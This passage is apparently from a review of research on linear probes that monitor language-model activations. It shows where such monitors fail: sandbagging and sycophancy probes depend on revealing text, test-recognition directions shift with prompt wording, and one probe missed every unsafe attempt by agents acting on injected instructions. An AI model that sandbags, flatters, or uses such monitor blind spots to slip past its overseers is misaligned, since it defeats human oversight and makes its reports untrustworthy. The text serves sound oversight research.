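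They then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For factual questions, a model's own activations did better in all nine comparisons. When the researchers added a larger model to the comparison, the advantage for the original three models averaged 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC across layers. Mathematics questions showed no consistent advantage.

This test may exaggerate the advantage, because a probe on a rival's activations may partly detect whether the rival itself will succeed. That signal is usually helpful, but it is always misleading on questions where only one of the two models succeeds. Even so, the advantage suggests that at least one model's activations contain information about its own success that these probes couldn't extract from the other's.

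### Truth or the model's opinion

A probe can also detect a property of the model other than the one its labels describe. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four language models to answer questions and then say whether their answers were correct. Correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed separate truth from the model's opinion.

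Lu built a simple probe from the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers, without giving it the models' opinions. When Lu built the probe on mathematics questions and tested it on film questions, or the reverse, it tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers the model rejected, in all eight comparisons. A monitor that had solved the problems again would tend to rank the correct answers higher.

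The result suggests that the probe follows something close to the model's own opinion, but other models might find the same wrong answers convincing. Testing this would require those models' activations or opinions. Lu also used only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and on which it judged its answers confidently. The result therefore doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

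### Errors that confidence doesn't reveal

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much probes can learn about a model's errors beyond what its confidence shows. Confidence here is the highest probability the model gives to any next token. The measure is the rank correlation between a probe's score and the model's log loss, after controlling for confidence and the length of the activation vector. For GPT-2, this adjustment reduced the correlation from 0.51 to 0.29. Across 14 models, it removed 60 per cent of the correlation on average, so most of what the probes found was available from the output.

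The remainder varied greatly between models. Pythia models share most of their training recipe but differ in size and shape. Three of them, all with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer, had adjusted correlations of about 0.10. The other six had correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. More flexible probes helped little. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they raised the test result from 0.13 to 0.17.

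That model's activations contained a readable signal early in training. The adjusted correlation fell from 0.31 after 1,000 steps to 0.11 at the end, although the model's predictions kept improving. The 1-billion-parameter model had a similar dip but recovered to 0.25.

The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. The three Pythia models with weak signals have the same number of layers and the same number of heads, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B also match in layers, heads and vector length, yet their correlations were 0.31 and 0.09, so the training recipe must matter too. An overseer should repeat the measurement on each model, because a probe that works on one may find little in another.

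Even a readable signal may catch few additional errors. Carmichael counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median. When the probe and the confidence monitor each flagged a fifth of GPT-2's tokens, the errors that only the probe caught made up 14.9 per cent of all errors. If the probe had flagged tokens at random, the figure would have been 13.0 per cent.

### Removing the evidence from the text

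Researchers can also remove the text that reveals a behaviour and test whether a probe still detects it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested probes for detecting sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out revealing text, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

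In a further test, the researchers trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. Probes scored 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging, they scored 0.51, which is close to guessing, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation.

These results are good evidence that the probes depended on text, but they don't rule out other information in the activations. The specially trained models may also represent the behaviour differently, and a stronger probe, or one trained on such models, might detect the behaviour.

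### Rewording the text

If a probe detects a meaning, it should still work when only the wording changes. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a drop in performance couldn't come from probes that had learned only the original wording.

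For Llama 3.1 8B, probes on simple statements started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. Their performance fell as the text became less likely under the model. The same general pattern appeared across ten models and four datasets, and on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Negating the statements was an exception, because it did not reduce the more flexible probe's performance.

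Some of the fall may have come from the text itself, since typos can make a statement unclear and automatic translation can introduce mistakes. But the results suggest that truth is easier to read from the models' activations when a statement has a familiar form. An overseer who tests a probe only on tidy sentences may therefore overestimate how well it works.

Rewording can also change the probe itself. Researchers who want to know whether a model recognises that someone is testing it often build a probe direction like this:

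direction = (average activations on prompts that announce a test) − (average activations on prompts that resemble ordinary use).

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, paired each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of suggesting ordinary use, keeping the task text identical, to get 36 directions for each model. Noël scored every direction on the same 400 prompts, using the layer where its AUROC was furthest from 0.5.

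Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the wording. It was positive for 21 wordings and negative for 15. A correlation over four models is fragile, but the wordings gave similar trends on separate halves of the test prompts, and positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other model families. Two published studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with model size, and both results fall within Noël's range.

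Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variation in scores. The models' ranking also changed with the wording, so adding more test prompts would hardly help. Noël estimates that ranking the models reliably would take about nine wordings, even if the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

The prompts labelled as tests were artificial multiple-choice questions, while the others were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built directions from randomly flipped labels, a version of the random-label controls for probes. These directions reached 70 to 116 per cent of the published scores for four models. A high score on these prompts therefore can't show that a model recognises a test, though the model may still do so.

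### Controls that separate reading a model from solving the task again

A fair comparison gives the text monitor the same labels as the probe and everything visible at the moment the probe is applied. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied this standard in four settings. Activations improved on the visible information for recognising high-stakes requests and for predicting refusals. In the two settings with AI agents, the evidence supported only the claim that a probe could read the property.

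A probe that ranks cases better may also be useless as an alarm. In one of Gao's agent settings, a probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether an agent would carry out an injected instruction. At a threshold meant to give a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it flagged none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

Each control addresses a different alternative explanation for a probe's success, and leaves others open.

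| Control | Result that favours reading the model | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A strong text monitor with the same labels | The probe does better | The monitored model has done work that a stronger text monitor could repeat |
| Another model's activations, where the models behave differently | The model's own activations do better | The rival's behaviour misleads its probe |
| The model's output probabilities | The probe adds to them | The probe computes the property from the text preserved in the activations |
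| A replay of the same text in a new context | The original run does better | The new context disturbs the model |
| Text without revealing words | The probe still works | Subtler clues remain in the text |
| New wordings and random labels | The real score holds up and the random one doesn't | The probe computes the property itself |

The most decisive comparison would use identical transcripts with opposite labels, because even the strongest text monitor would then have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. In an unaltered network, the same complete transcript always produces the same activations. To create such pairs, researchers have to change the activations, as Oldfield and colleagues did with their random vector, or train two versions of a model to write the same text for different reasons.

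A probe that separates two such versions must be using internal information, but it may only be detecting which version the activations came from. To rule this out, researchers could train several models of each kind and test the probe on models it was not trained on.
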